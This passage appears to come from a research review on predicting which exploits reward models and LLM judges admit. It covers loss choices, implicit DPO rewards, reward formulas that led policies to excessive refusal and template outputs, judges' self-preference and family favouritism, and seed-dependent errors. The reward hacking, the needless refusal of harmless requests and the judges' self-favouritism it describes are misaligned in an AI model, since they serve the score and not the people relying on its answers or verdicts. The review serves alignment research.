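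The forecast about margins was correct when the margin was part of the loss formula. Accuracy on Chat-Hard, the category that pairs good answers with great ones, fell by 1.8 to 2.9 points across all three models. Using the margin as a weight lowered accuracy for the two small models but raised it for the large one. The forecast about regression was wrong. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the ratings did miss real differences, but the regression model still scored 84.2% on Chat-Hard, compared with 80.3% for the plain loss. One possible reason is that ratings also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, which gives the model more to learn from.

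*HelpSteer2-Preference* also tested generative reward models trained on the annotators' written reasons. A model that wrote a justification before its verdict scored 88.1%, while one that gave only the verdict scored 90.0%. Training on the reasons didn't make the verdicts more accurate, and it made them less accurate on mathematics and coding.

Other comparisons disagree about which loss is best. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently beat the several alternatives they tried. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that classifiers, which label each response on its own, generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on two datasets, with five seeds each. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) held other settings constant while comparing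 five losses for a model that checks reasoning, and found that two of the alternatives sometimes beat its standard classification loss. The differences may be small partly because the objectives overlap. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on individual scores also lowers an upper limit on the error in ranking pairs.

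Few experiments vary only the loss, and they all measure how accurately the reward model ranks responses or how good its selected responses are. None measures whether changing the loss changes which exploits the reward model admits. A forecaster can derive an expected weakness from the loss, but the regression result shows that such a derivation can easily be wrong.

### The implicit reward of direct preference optimization

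Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the difference between two language models as a reward, using the formula already used to compare Gemma with Llama. Here the two models are the chat model before training (π₀) and after training (π). The formula's constant c(x) cancels within a pair, so developers can put the remaining term, λ · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), directly into the Bradley–Terry loss. The trained chat model also works as an evaluator, called an *implicit reward model*. An *explicit* reward model computes its score with the usual added layer.

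Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*) studied why implicit reward models tend to rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, although both can share the same base model, data and loss. One explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The researchers tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. The task is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time but never produced one, so it didn't need to learn to write correct routes in order to recognize them.

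Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on exact wording. They study what one training pair does to the score of a new response, assuming that training leaves the internal states alone. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻),

so the new response gains if its internal state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Internal states largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response gains too. For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. When two different tokens would fit equally well in the same place, raising the probability of one can lower the other's. Training on a chosen response can therefore reduce the score of its paraphrase.

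The extreme case is a one-token response. The implicit loss for a pair then depends only on the output weights of the chosen and rejected tokens, so training on that pair changes no other output weights. The relative scores of two tokens that never appeared in training stay the same however long training lasts, and accuracy on them remains at 50%. An explicit model can rank the same tokens correctly if the base model's internal states separate good answers from bad ones.

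Razin and colleagues then trained all the weights. In one experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, with only four versions of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones reversed the preference and were right only 2% of the time.

The effect was milder with realistic data. These figures are averages over six base models, with three seeds each, trained on UltraFeedback.

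| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75% | 65% |
| Paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

Implicit models did better on mathematics and code despite their sensitivity to wording. But when the researchers trained on mathematics instead, explicit models reached 99% accuracy on mathematics answers with a different surface form, while implicit models stayed near chance at 52%.

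This is the best evidence that the form of the score can determine what kind of weakness a reward model has, since the base model, data and loss were the same. A forecaster would expect an implicit reward model to overrate stock phrases from its chosen responses and underrate the same content worded differently. Razin and colleagues didn't train policies against these models, so it isn't known whether a policy would learn the phrases. They found that generative reward models scored by the probability of answering "Yes" behave like explicit ones, which suggests that replacing the added layer with a written verdict doesn't by itself create the problem.

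### When the scoring rule is written down

Exploits are easiest to predict when developers write the reward as a formula, because anyone can calculate the reward a lazy strategy would get. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used formulas instead of a learned evaluator to train models that answer questions about images. One formula scored only the decision to answer or refuse.

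| Request | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

If a policy assigns probability p to a request being risky and 1 − p to it being harmless, the expected score is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering. Refusing has the higher expected score whenever p is above one third, so a policy that can't tell risky requests from harmless ones should refuse many harmless ones. On ambiguous requests, refusing always scores higher.

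The makeup of the training set makes the forecast more precise. With 415 harmless requests and 234 risky ones, refusing everything earns an average of 0.12 points and answering everything earns −0.12, so neither strategy has much advantage. In the other training set, which includes 260 ambiguous requests, refusing everything earns 0.72 and answering everything earns about zero. The calculation predicts excessive refusal, and more of it when the training set includes the ambiguous requests.

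Yao and colleagues found both reward hacking and an increase in refusals. A larger model, acting as judge, classified 42.6% of the smallest policy's responses as reward hacking after training without ambiguous requests, and 48.1% in the ambiguous setting. The judge's instructions listed needless refusal as a form of hacking, so the measure was well suited to finding this predicted exploit but might have missed others.

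A revised rule added a small penalty for refusing ambiguous requests and gave points for using the words of a reference answer. The hacking rate for the smallest policy fell from 42.6% to 25.5%. The researchers then added points for naming things visible in the image, and the rate rose again at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. This could happen because the extra points are proportional to the square root of the share of listed items that a response mentions. With 19 items on the list, which is about average, a policy can earn 23% of the maximum by naming just one, without understanding the image.

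When a vision-language model, rather than a keyword list, checked the evidence, adding the evidence reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues credit the more reliable checker, but the task also changed to questions about charts, so the checker may not account for the whole difference.

Rules about form have equally predictable results. On the chart questions, a reward for format alone rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. A deliberately extreme rule gave five points for one exact refusal sentence, one point for near misses and −1 for almost everything else. In the worst runs under this rule, the model produced almost nothing but a fixed template. Leaving a criterion out of a rule can have the same effect as rewarding the wrong thing. For example, a reward for factual consistency alone produces summaries that are too short.

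Even a fully written rule doesn't determine how often a policy will use the exploit. Under the original refusal rule, the hacking rate fell from 42.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The payoffs were the same, but a larger model is probably better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, so it has less to gain from refusing when in doubt.

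## Language models as judges and their favour for related models

A judge that developers only prompt has no preference dataset or reward-model loss for a forecaster to study. Most companies say little about how they turned the pretrained model into an assistant, so forecasters often know only the judge's developer, model family, size and release date. The best-studied forecast from these facts is that a judge will favour its own writing, and perhaps that of related models, much as reward models slightly favour text from their base model's family.

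### Self-preference and self-recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles and then judge the summaries. Each judge compared its own summary with another of the same article, with no indication of who had written either. A judge's *self-preference* score was the probability it gave to its own summary being better, averaged over both orders of presentation.

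A judge's self-preference score can be high simply because it writes better summaries. But if two judges applied the same standard to both sets of summaries, their scores would add up to 1, since any increase in one would be matched by a decrease in the other. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair was favouring itself.

The researchers suspected that the judges favoured these summaries because they recognized them. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of the other models and of people with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and across the fine-tuned versions self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring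 the summary that carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset, and it made no difference for Llama 2 on either dataset.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model should usually prefer its own answers, because they are usually right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated deserved from undeserved self-preference using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models.

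The models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. In mathematics comparisons where exactly one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen model was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Among the models tested, the stronger ones made fewer mistakes but tended to choose their own answer more often when it was wrong.

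That last result looks like favouritism, but there is a simpler explanation. A judge that got a problem wrong probably doesn't understand it, and might be fooled by a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Write s(A, B) for the probability that the judge votes for answer A over answer B. The undeserved preference for its own work is then

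s(own wrong answer, correct answer) − s(another model's wrong answer, correct answer).

Across 37,448 comparisons, including repeats of four earlier studies' experiments, the second term accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The result held when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries disappeared, and it chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. However, there were only 59 such summaries in one dataset and 104 in the other, and GPT-5 had decided which were inferior.

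The remaining tenth is spread unevenly. The table shows the excess preference for the judge's own wrong answers, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Judge | Mathematics | Factual questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 |
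| Gemma 2 9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

The larger model shows more self-preference than the smaller one in all nine comparisons. Family matters too, because the large Qwen model favours its own mistakes in mathematics and the large Llama model doesn't. But someone who knew only that a judge was a Llama model could not have predicted even the direction of the effect on factual questions. The large models also made few mistakes to test, and the largest Qwen model made only 20 in mathematics.

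Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own errors less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped in some cases but often made the Qwen models worse.

### Favour for the family

Developers often use a large model to judge a smaller related one, but rarely have a model grade its own answers against a rival's. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how being related to a model affects a judge's choices, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge saw its own responses.

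The obvious way to measure the bias is to ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen's responses more than it supports everyone else's. It did, by 16 points, while the Yi judge showed no such preference. But Qwen's responses were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the responses fixed and compared the judges:

lift(f) = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges j,

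where P(j, f) is the share of support that judge j gives to responses from family f. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift for Yi was also 7.6 points, so the first method had mistaken a difference in quality for a difference in bias. Gemma's lift was 8.4 points and Llama's 3.4. Adjusting for the verdicts of two human annotators, on the comparisons where they agreed, left the effect intact.

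In a repeat with smaller judges from the same families, Gemma again had the largest lift (11.5 points) and Llama the smallest (3.1 points). This is weak evidence for a stable family trait, since there are only four families and the margins of error are wide.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested newer models, including closed ones. Twelve judges were each given a program and a test, and asked whether the program would pass. For programs that failed, the paper divides how often a judge wrongly passed its own programs by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. It calculates the same ratio for models related to the judge. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. A second benchmark, HealthBench, used written criteria for medical conversations, with the majority vote of five models as the reference.

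| Judge | Own programs | Relatives' programs | Own medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of tests. It probably wrongly passed few programs of any kind, and a ratio of two small rates can be very large. Strong models also make subtler mistakes, which explains some of the effect. Among the programs that all the judges found hardest to assess, the ratio for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell to 1.1, but GPT-5's was still 13.7.

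A model family's record on one task or in one generation is a poor guide to its behaviour on another task or in the next generation. Both OpenAI models stand out on programs, which suggests a family trait, but only GPT-5 stands out on medical answers. The largest Qwen 2.5 model favoured its own wrong code in the tests by Roytburg and colleagues, while the largest Qwen 3 model here did not.

The format of the judge's prompt is sometimes a better guide, and it is known in advance. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when a judge picked the better of two responses than when it checked one response against a list of criteria. On the medical benchmark, judges were especially lenient toward their own responses on criteria about communication, and less so on criteria about following instructions.

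### Recognition or predictability?

A judge might favour its family's text because it recognizes the source or because it finds the text predictable. The second explanation is more useful to a forecaster who has the judge's weights, since they can calculate the probability the judge assigns to each word of a response without asking for a verdict. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned about twice the probability, on average, to words in their own family's responses as to words in other families' responses. Adjusting for these probabilities reduced the coefficient for family membership by 61%, though a significant effect remained.

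Pombal and colleagues found more support for recognition. They asked nine open judges whether they had written each program. The favouritism ratio was 1.88 for programs a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it said it had not written. Among the programs judges found most predictable, regardless of author, the ratio was still 1.48. Neither study varied a response's predictability while keeping its quality the same, so the cause is still unknown.

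If predictability is part of the cause, the formula for an optimized policy shows what would follow. Suppose a judge's score is the quality of a response, q(x, y), plus a bonus w times the log-probability that the judge's own model, π_J, gives to that response. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π₀(y | x) · π_J(y | x)^(w/λ) · exp( q(x, y) / λ ).

Training would pull the policy towards answers the judge would have written itself. Suppose two answers are equally good, the judge's model is four times as likely to write the first as the second, and w equals λ. A policy that starts out writing both equally often ends up writing the first four times as often, while a policy from the judge's family that starts at 4 to 1 ends up at 16 to 1.

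The likely exploit would therefore be stock phrasing and a loss of variety, even when the judge and policy are related. A fixed bonus for family membership would cancel out, as it does with reward models. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but none of these studies trained a policy to test this.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small "student" model on text written by a larger one, so a student can be related to a judge without belonging to its family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines whether judges favour students related to them in this way. The paper's leakage score measures how much a judge's relation to a student raises that student's win rate. When the judge and the model that wrote the training data were different models from the same series, the average score was 8.9%.

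The score was higher, at 19.3%, when the model that wrote the training data had itself been trained on the judge's text. This Mistral model answered the same instructions, and a new Mistral model was trained on its answers. The judge favoured the new model even though that model had not been trained on any text the judge had written. Using different instructions did not remove the effect.

A forecaster therefore can't learn a model's full lineage from its family name. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also identifies a judge's post-training data and the style of the responses as two factors that affect self-preference. If a company doesn't disclose whose text it trained its judge on, outsiders can't tell which models the judge will favour. But a policy's developer knows whether they trained the policy on the judge's outputs. If they did, the policy can already write in a style that the judge rewards.

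### Do different families make the same mistakes?

A policy can gain more from a judge's outright mistakes, such as accepting a false proof, than from the judge's favouritism towards related models. If models from one family made the same mistakes and other families made different ones, an earlier model's known mistakes would be a good basis for predicting those of a later model in the same family.

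*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found some support for this. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they were substantially more likely to pick the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, regardless of developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

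Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do so less than once. In about half of the errors on those items, the judges saw a contradiction where people saw none.

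Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation in the panel was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the judges chose the better of two responses, the gap between same-family and different-family judges widened to 0.11, so family may matter more in the kind of task that evaluators perform. But Kohli had only two same-family pairs, both of leading models. The earlier study covered more than 350 models, many of them weaker, which may be why family mattered more there.

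Language models also make similar errors on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

These results make a judge's mistakes easier to predict, but lineage adds little to the prediction. Someone who expects a new judge to make the same mistakes as other leading models will often be right without knowing who built it. Measured similarity between models may predict shared mistakes better than the family name does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored pairs of models by how much their inferred ways of generating text differed. Shared failures, on a scale where 0 is chance, averaged 0.17 in the fifth of pairs that differed least and 0.09 in the fifth that differed most.

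Shared mistakes also limit the protection from using several judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced favouritism towards GPT-5's programs, from a ratio of 20 to 4, but did not eliminate it. An exploit that works on one judge may well work on the others, as the invented refusal policy described earlier did.

### Which weaknesses run in families

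Several benchmarks now test judges for many biases at once. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve. Seven involve features that a policy controls: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. The others involve the order of the responses, claims about what most people prefer, filler that imitates second thoughts, and cues to gender or race. The researchers took pairs of responses that people had already ranked and added one irrelevant feature at a time. They measured bias only on pairs that the judge had ranked correctly before the change, to avoid mistaking a failure to follow the question for bias.

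One study tested eleven judges that write out their verdicts and seven that give only a score, and found significant biases in both kinds, with large differences between individual judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) runs nine bias tests on seven language-model judges and eight models built to return a decision directly. But there seems to be no published test of whether judges' full bias profiles cluster by family or by size, so for now the evidence on clustering comes from single weaknesses.

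Position bias differs widely between model families. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two responses, the Gemma judge changed its verdict in 79% of cases, Yi in 53%, Llama in 47% and Qwen in 42%. Random error can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that picks its preferred response with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A judge that picked the first response 88% of the time, regardless of content, would have Gemma's rate. But Panickssery and colleagues found reversal rates of 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4, so two generations from one developer can differ almost as much as two families. Position bias makes verdicts less informative, but a policy can't exploit it because it can't choose where its response appears.

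Gaps in skill follow model family more closely, at least in mathematics. On *RewardBench 2*, where the evaluator picks the one good response out of four, Malik and colleagues report mathematics scores of 90% and 85% for two Gemini models used as judges, and 75% for each of two Claude models. But on questions with several right answers, the Claude models scored 84 and 67, further apart than the two families' averages. An ordinary mathematics test would reveal a judge's weakness in mathematics, as it does for a reward model's base model, so a forecaster needn't rely on the family name.

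Lineage is therefore most useful for predicting that a judge will overrate text like its own. Every family in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues did so, although by only a few points, and a forecaster also needs to know the judge's size and the task to predict the strength of the effect. Lineage is much less useful for predicting the exploits that developers meet most often. The three commercial judges that overrated long and vague answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* came from three different companies, so knowing the company adds little to a forecast of those weaknesses. Judges do sometimes differ, as when GPT-4o-mini favoured long responses more than people did and Qwen2.5-7B favoured them less, but comparing one model from each family can't show whether the difference comes from the family, the size or the particular version.

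## How much random seeds decide

If a developer trains a reward model twice with the same base model, preference data and loss function but different seeds, the two resulting models will differ, because small early differences can grow during training. If they overrate different things, even a forecaster who knew everything about the training except the seed could only estimate the probability that a given exploit would work.

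### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training pairs but aren't used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave very differently once the inputs shift. A reward model's inputs always shift when a policy trains against it, because the policy moves away from the kinds of responses that annotators compared.

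In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, 100 times on the same data with different random seeds. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Held-out accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with the subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

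According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 models fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that does little more than compare the words in the two sentences. The groups also occupy separate regions of the loss landscape, so a model's group can be identified from its trained weights but not from its training recipe. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this *decision-basis multiplicity*, meaning that near-optimal models rely on different features of the input.

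Some failures don't depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any model that fitted those images well would have learned to use it. They call this a *structural* failure, and a forecaster could predict it from the data. An underspecified model's mistakes differ from run to run, so a forecaster can't tell from the data alone which ones a particular model will make.

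### Twenty-five reward models from one recipe

The most thorough test of seeds in reward models dates from 2023 and used small models. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their seed, which also determined which part of a large text collection each run saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on each task with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

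Two of the tasks used preference pairs, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for replies from a helpful assistant. The table shows how accurately the 25 models ranked held-out pairs, with the standard deviation, and how often two of them picked the same response out of 16. Two models picking at random would agree 6% of the time.

| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
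|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Accuracy barely varied, but two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Changing only the fine-tuning seed changed which response the model picked in 30% to 45% of cases, and the effect was larger in larger models.

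Two reward models can pick different responses and both choose well, because several of the 16 may be about equally good. A better measure than disagreement is how much of the gain in score remains when another reward model scores the same pick. With the largest sets of candidates (64 summaries or 32 replies), a model that differed only in its fine-tuning seed gave 89% to 94% of the gain that the choosing model did. A model with a different pretraining seed gave 74% to 81%, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the apparent improvement depended on which model did the choosing. That share was only slightly smaller with two candidates.

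As a summarization policy was trained with reinforcement learning against one reward model, the 25 models agreed less and less about how to rank its outputs. Agreement fell most when the drift penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

Averaging several reward models' scores cancels errors that only one of them makes, so the benefit of averaging shows how much damage those errors do. Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistant policies against their smallest reward models, then scored the policies with a larger T5 reward model. With the drift penalty λ at 0.025, policies trained against a single reward model scored −0.35 on average. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining seed raised the score to 0.04, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 1.22. With a stronger penalty, λ at 0.1, all three scores were between 1.43 and 1.51, so chance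 errors did serious harm in these runs only when the policy could drift far.

### The errors that every seed shared

Averaging can't remove an error that all the models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. In a simple version of their model, evaluator j's error on a response is c + u_j, where c is common to all the evaluators and u_j belongs to that one alone. For J evaluators,

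variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J
expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J.

If both variances are 1, averaging five evaluators reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 1. Disagreement between evaluators depends only on u, so five reward models that all overrate flattery by the same amount will show no disagreement about it.

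Eisenstein and colleagues found five such shared errors by examining the outputs of policies trained with reinforcement learning against the 770-million-parameter reward models. In each case, training against the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds produced the same behaviour as training against the individual models.

| Task | What the policies learned | The preference data |
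|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Lists in about half of replies | Lists in about 8% of preferred and rejected replies alike |
| Summaries | Twice the length | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Summaries | Twice the overlap with the original post | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| Factual consistency | Shorter summaries | Not preference pairs |
| Factual consistency | Fewer numbers | Not preference pairs |

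For factual consistency, the reward models scored whether a summary followed from a news article, and they were trained on examples labelled one at a time. A short summary without numbers contains little that could contradict the article. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led its policy to this simple strategy, which would explain why averaging helped so little on this task.

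Some shared errors also seemed to come from the preference labels. The larger T5 model used for scoring was trained on the same labels as the small ones. Judging the policies instead with PaLM 2, a general model not trained on those labels, revealed more reward hacking.

Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose every evaluator scores replies with lists one point higher. The scores would be the same whether lists make replies one point better or every evaluator overrates them by one point. Training evaluators with more seeds can therefore show a developer which preferences are stable, but the developer still needs some kind of outside judge to tell which of those are wrong.

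### More lists, with no preference for them in the labels

Of these results, the growth of lists is the hardest to forecast from label counts. Some datasets have a countable skew towards lists, but here lists were equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so counting would have predicted no change. For summary length and copying, counting would at least have predicted the right direction.

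One possible explanation is that there was a skew too small to notice. Eisenstein and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting policy on the preferred replies, so it probably used lists about 8% of the time. Going from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5. Under the formula for an optimized policy, with λ at 0.05 as in one of their list experiments, the bonus needed is

0.05 × log(11.5) ≈ 0.12 points.

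A reward model would learn a bonus of that size if lists won just 53% of the pairs in which only one reply had a list. A forecaster would need about a thousand such pairs to distinguish 53% from an even split, which would mean going through about 7,000 pairs in total if lists occurred independently in the two replies. A skew that small is easy to overlook in rounded percentages, but training with a weak drift penalty could still turn it into a habit.

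Another possibility is that the reward models had no bias towards lists. If the policy's list replies happened to be its better ones, selecting for quality would also select for lists. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created this situation deliberately by fine-tuning a Qwen model so that, on some prompts, its good responses tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones didn't. They then ran best-of-n with four outside reward models, all of which gave higher scores to the version without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. Even so, the selected responses mentioned "AI" more often as n grew.

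The effect depended on how strongly "AI" was linked with quality. In a related experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained new reward models on labelled responses from policies with a weaker link or none. When the responses with "AI" were only slightly better, their share rose from 11% with one sample to 33% with 16. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise. If lists spread among the assistant's replies for this reason, the habit wasn't an exploit in the sense used here, because the evaluator didn't overrate lists. A forecaster would have had to examine the policy's samples to predict it.

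Eisenstein and colleagues offer a third explanation, which is that reward models trained with different seeds may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, even though they tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad. For example, models that had learned to reward replies for naming several specific things might score long lists very highly, because annotators rarely saw such lists. A bias inherited from the base model, such as the possible one towards bold type, could have the same effect.

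Counterfactual pairs could have separated some of these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. If the reward models had preferred a list to the same content in prose, the cause would lie in the reward models, and otherwise in the policy's samples.

Chance also played some part. Lists reached about 50% of replies with only three of the five reward models. Each policy's training has its own randomness, so the result doesn't show whether the other two reward models rewarded lists less or their policies just exploited that reward less.

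### What a forecaster could know before training

Errors that recur with every seed must come from something the models share, such as the data, the task or the architecture. Because these exist before training, such errors are predictable in principle. In these experiments, the type of exploit depended on the task and stayed the same across seeds. But the list case shows that an error can be shared by all the models and still be very hard to predict from the training recipe.

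A forecaster can find seed-specific errors only in trained weights, but some of those weights exist before fine-tuning. When a developer starts from a downloaded model, the effects of the pretraining seed are already fixed, and a forecaster can look for them by querying that model. Only the fine-tuning seed is still unknown, so the relevant agreement rates are the 55% to 70% for models with the same pretraining seed.

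Chance differences between seeds limit how accurately anyone can predict a weakness from the training recipe. Suppose half of all recipes produce a certain weakness in 70% of seeds and the other half in 30%. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. One who knows each recipe's rate would predict 0.7 or 0.3 and score 0.21. That forecaster's skill, the reduction in Brier score relative to the base-rate forecast, is 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 16%, and no study of the recipe could improve on it. If the rates were 95% and 5%, the limit would be 81%. Nobody has published such rates for a current reward model, so it is unknown which case is closer to the truth.

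When reward models have similar benchmark scores but different weaknesses, the difference is not necessarily due to chance. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned the Llama-based Skywork model on 1,000 extra pairs in which harmful advice was labelled the better response. One version used only medical advice and another only financial advice. On test pairs from eight fields, the original model never preferred the harmful advice, while the altered versions preferred it 88% and 98% of the time. Their overall scores on *RewardBench 2* fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 and 79.0, still above the unaltered Qwen-based Skywork model's 77.9. A similar model trained to prefer politer medical advice chose the harmful response in only 10% of pairs. The preference for harm therefore came from the content of the added pairs, which a forecaster could have read.

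### Evidence from current models

No one appears to have repeated the five-by-five experiment with current reward models, and the closest work omits most of what made it informative. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) trained ten final layers on top of one frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The ten scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied across the ten layers, so their scores differed by more than an arbitrary constant.

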